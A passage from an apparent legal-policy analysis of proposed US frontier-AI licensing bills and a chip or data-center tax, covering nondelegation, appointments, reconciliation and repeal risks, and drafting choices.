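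Congress should have the agency sue for these penalties instead of imposing them itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties. AI safety fines look more like the workplace safety fines that a 1977 decision allowed without a jury, but going to court would avoid a dispute over which ruling applies.

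The July FRONTIER text requires the regulator to follow the APA's ordinary public-comment procedure. Unless a licensing statute provides otherwise, a developer that is refused approval would normally bring an APA claim in a federal trial court. Congress could instead send such cases to one appeals court, which would remove a stage of litigation and prevent developers from choosing a sympathetic judge.

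### An excise on data centers

The main tax proposal, a data center excise, is less advanced than the licensing bills. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, issued a white paper on it in August 2026. The white paper has no legal force, and a court could judge the tax only from statutory language saying what is taxed.

A tax on operating a data center, measured for instance by electricity or hours of computing, would be much safer than a tax on owning one, which would be risky because it could count as a direct tax. At a hypothetical $20 per megawatt-hour, a cluster of 20,000 H100 accelerators drawing 25 megawatts all year would use 219,000 megawatt-hours and owe about $4.4 million for the year. If each chip cost $30,000, the model tax on the same cluster would be a one-time $150 million.

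Such a charge would cover chips that companies had already installed, which the model tax does not. It would also face fewer trade objections, since it would apply equally to imported and American chips in the same building. But to match the model tax over five years, the rate would have to be almost $137 per megawatt-hour, which would give companies a strong reason to build abroad.

### How much Congress can leave to an agency

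Even a statute that clearly authorizes an agency to act can be challenged on the ground that Congress has handed over its own lawmaking power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for giving a government body too much discretion only twice, both times in 1935, but several justices want a stricter rule.

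In June 2025, challengers lost an important case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, over the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their rate every quarter by dividing the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. The rate had climbed from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 36 percent without a new vote in Congress. The challengers argued that the payments were a tax and that Congress had to set either a rate or a limit on the total.

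The Court rejected that argument 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote that the same test applies whether or not a charge is a tax. The statute required the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" to support the fund, which meant neither too little nor too much. It also described whom the fund should help and with what services. Kagan added that a numerical limit could be meaningless, since Congress could set it absurdly high and still satisfy the challengers. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, replied that the power to tax is different and that Congress had set no real limit on this one.

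Congress could let the Treasury adjust the chip tax if the statute explained how. The Supreme Court upheld an increase in an import duty in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the case that the phrase "intelligible principle" comes from. Congress had let the president change a duty by up to half to equalize production costs at home and abroad, and President Coolidge had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six.

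A chip tax might similarly start at 25 percent and let the Treasury choose a rate between 15 and 35 percent to keep annual growth in computing capacity near a stated target. That would satisfy the majority's test in *Consumers' Research*, and the 35 percent ceiling would address much of the dissent's objection. A statute that let the Treasury charge any rate it considered wise would invite a much more serious challenge.

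A chip statute could let the Treasury add to the list of taxed chips any processor that exceeds a set speed on the arithmetic used in AI. The Superfund tax on imported chemicals provides a model. It lets the Treasury add a substance to its list when taxed chemicals make up a set share of the substance's ingredients by weight, originally half and now a fifth. A speed threshold would be easier to defend than a power to add any chip "important to AI", which could cover memory, networking equipment or a laptop processor.

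The July FRONTIER text sets out an unusually detailed principle for the model license. It requires the regulator to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, taking account of better algorithms, better hardware, training costs and inflation. Its definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The principle should easily pass the test the Court applied in 2025.

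The bill's weakness is that the regulator can raise the threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take only 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later. The regulator could not cover the newer model without a new act of Congress. The bill requires a review every two years and a published explanation, so a developer could try to sue over a refusal to raise the threshold, but someone who wanted it lowered would have no grounds to sue.

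The SAFE AI draft's limits on growth need the most care. Courts have accepted broad instructions to agencies, such as one telling the Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". But a power to decide how fast an industry may advance is large enough that Congress should name the dangers that justify a limit and require evidence of them. That would also reduce the risk that courts read the statute narrowly under the major questions doctrine.

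### Private inspectors

Both MONITOR and FRONTIER depend on private organizations to test models. In September, Schiff had written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions he had heard. But in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a coal law partly because it let some mining companies set binding wages and hours for others.

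*Consumers' Research* shows how an agency can lawfully use private help. A private company estimates the phone fund's costs, and the challengers argued that it was really setting the rate. The Court disagreed because the company answers to the FCC, which reviews the estimates and decides the rate.

The July FRONTIER bill requires would-be inspectors to explain how they would approach "prescribing" corrective action when they find a problem. If a developer had to obey those instructions, a private body would be exercising government power. If the inspector only recommended a change and a Commerce official decided whether to order it, the arrangement would be much like the phone fund. The bill's conflict-of-interest rules also help its legal defense, because the 1936 case involved companies regulating their own competitors.

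### Who controls the regulator

A developer might prefer a regulator that the president cannot control, particularly after the disputes between the Trump administration and Anthropic. Congress has traditionally tried to provide one through commissions whose members the president can remove only for cause. The Supreme Court allowed this for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) but has since repeatedly narrowed that decision. In 2020, it ruled that the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could not have such protection.

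In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming cause. The Supreme Court let her removal stand while the case continued and heard arguments in *Trump v. Slaughter* that December. Any protection from removal that the case leaves to members of commissions like the FTC would do little for the three AI proposals, because they put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time.

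The July FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote. The Constitution allows this only for an "inferior" officer, one whom a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement for a panel of medical experts because the health secretary could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations.

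The Under Secretary's appointment is therefore safe only if the Secretary can review the Under Secretary's decisions. If Congress protected the Under Secretary from dismissal to make the job more independent, it would weaken the argument that the Under Secretary is an inferior officer. Congress could avoid this trade-off by requiring Senate confirmation, but a political fight could then leave the job empty.

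Developers could raise these structural claims early, because the Court held in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) that companies can take them to a trial judge without first going through the agency's own hearings. A defect in removal protection does not usually void an agency's decisions, because the challenger must show that the defect caused harm. Yet in 2025 the Fifth Circuit halted unfinished labor board proceedings against SpaceX because of the board's removal protections. Courts in Texas could do the same to an AI agency whose officials have such protections.

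A law's durability also depends on the president, who can decline to enforce it. After the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. Courts rarely order an agency to bring enforcement cases. A licensing requirement is especially vulnerable because officials can also approve every application.

An administration could also fail to enforce the chip tax, but the company would still owe it. If a company files no return, the government can assess the tax at any time, so any later administration could demand the $75 million with interest. The government usually has only five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a company that trained a model without a license could eventually be safe from fines.

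### Passing and repealing each law

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a tax without the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd rule limits what else the bill can contain. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose budget effects are "merely incidental" to its policy. The Senate then needs 60 votes to keep the provision.

The model tax would easily qualify for a reconciliation bill, since it could raise tens of billions of dollars a year. The model license would not qualify, even if applicants paid a fee, because its main purpose is to control training. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, rejected a $15 minimum wage for such a bill, even though budget analysts estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years.

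Congress has already tried to attach AI policy to federal funding in a budget reconciliation bill. In June 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee worried that a ten-year ban on state AI regulation would break the Byrd rule, so it made compliance a condition of broadband funding, as Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Sponsors of a licensing bill could likewise offer money to developers that accept federal testing, but a company could refuse the testing by giving up the money.

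The Byrd rule is also why senators eliminated the tax on silencers but kept the registry. They first wanted to take silencers out of the National Firearms Act altogether, but the parliamentarian advised that this broke the rule.

A chip tax that comes with location reports and training disclosures faces a conflict between constitutional law and Senate procedure. The reports and disclosures are constitutionally safest as separate requirements under the commerce power. But the more a requirement looks like independent regulation, the less likely it is to survive in a reconciliation bill. Congress would probably have to pass the tax by simple majority through reconciliation and find 60 Senate votes for any requirement beyond ordinary tax records.

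The Senate can pass a tax through reconciliation with 51 votes, and a later Senate can repeal it the same way. In 1990 Congress used reconciliation to put a 10 percent tax on expensive boats, aircraft, cars, furs and jewelry. Boat builders blamed it for layoffs, and in 1993 another reconciliation law repealed it for everything except cars. Similarly, in 2017 the Senate voted 51–48 for a tax bill that reduced to zero the insurance payment the Supreme Court had upheld in *NFIB*.

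Repealing a chip tax would be harder than ending the insurance payment in one respect, because it would raise the deficit. Budget analysts expected that ending the insurance payment would save more than $300 billion over ten years, because fewer people would buy subsidized insurance. Reconciliation bars provisions that raise deficits beyond the years the budget covers, usually ten, so a permanent repeal of the chip tax would need savings elsewhere in the bill. Congress could suspend the tax temporarily without those savings and later renew the suspension.

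The license would be much harder to repeal because opponents would need 60 Senate votes, but they could weaken it with fewer. The 2025 reconciliation law left the fuel-economy standards for cars in force but reduced the civil penalty for breaking them to zero. It also cut the CFPB's maximum funding almost in half. A future majority could likewise eliminate the fines for violating the license requirement and cut the AI agency's funding, leaving the agency without the penalties or staff to enforce it.

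The Congressional Review Act also lets Congress cancel a new agency rule by simple majority within a limited time. The agency may not then issue a rule that is substantially the same unless a new law allows it. Congress canceled 16 rules this way in 2017 and 2018. If an agency lowered the threshold to 10^25 and Congress rejected the change, the agency might be unable to lower it again.

All of these routes also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Until then, a simple majority would be enough to enact a chip tax only if he agreed to it.

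### Drafting choices

The most useful choice for the tax is to set a starting rate of 25 percent in the statute and let the Treasury change it only within a fixed range. If a court struck down the Treasury's power to adjust the rate, the 25 percent rate could remain in force. The tax bill should require only the serial numbers and sales records that auditors need, and leave location reports and training disclosures to a separate law.

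Congress can make repeal less attractive by spending the revenue on something many voters value. The federal gasoline tax has paid for highways since 1956, and states and construction companies have defended it ever since. Luxury taxes had no comparable supporters. A chip tax that paid for retraining in every state would have more defenders than one that went into the general budget.

A licensing law needs a threshold that the agency can raise or lower for reasons stated in the statute. A Senate-confirmed official should make the final decision on each application, and private inspectors should only advise. Congress should also make deliberate violations a crime and let the government ask a judge to stop an unlicensed run, so that the law could still be enforced if a reconciliation bill cut its fines to zero.

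The hardest choice for Congress is how to treat an application when the agency fails to act. Letting a training run begin after 60 days protects developers from endless delay and helps the law withstand a free-speech challenge. But a president who disliked the law could then defeat it by leaving the agency without staff, because every application would be approved automatically. If applications were instead refused by default, the same neglect would stop frontier training entirely and encourage developers to challenge the whole law. Congress could instead let a developer take an overdue application to a federal judge, who would decide within 30 days whether it met the statute's criteria. Judges would need technical advisers, but licensing would continue even if the agency stopped processing applications.
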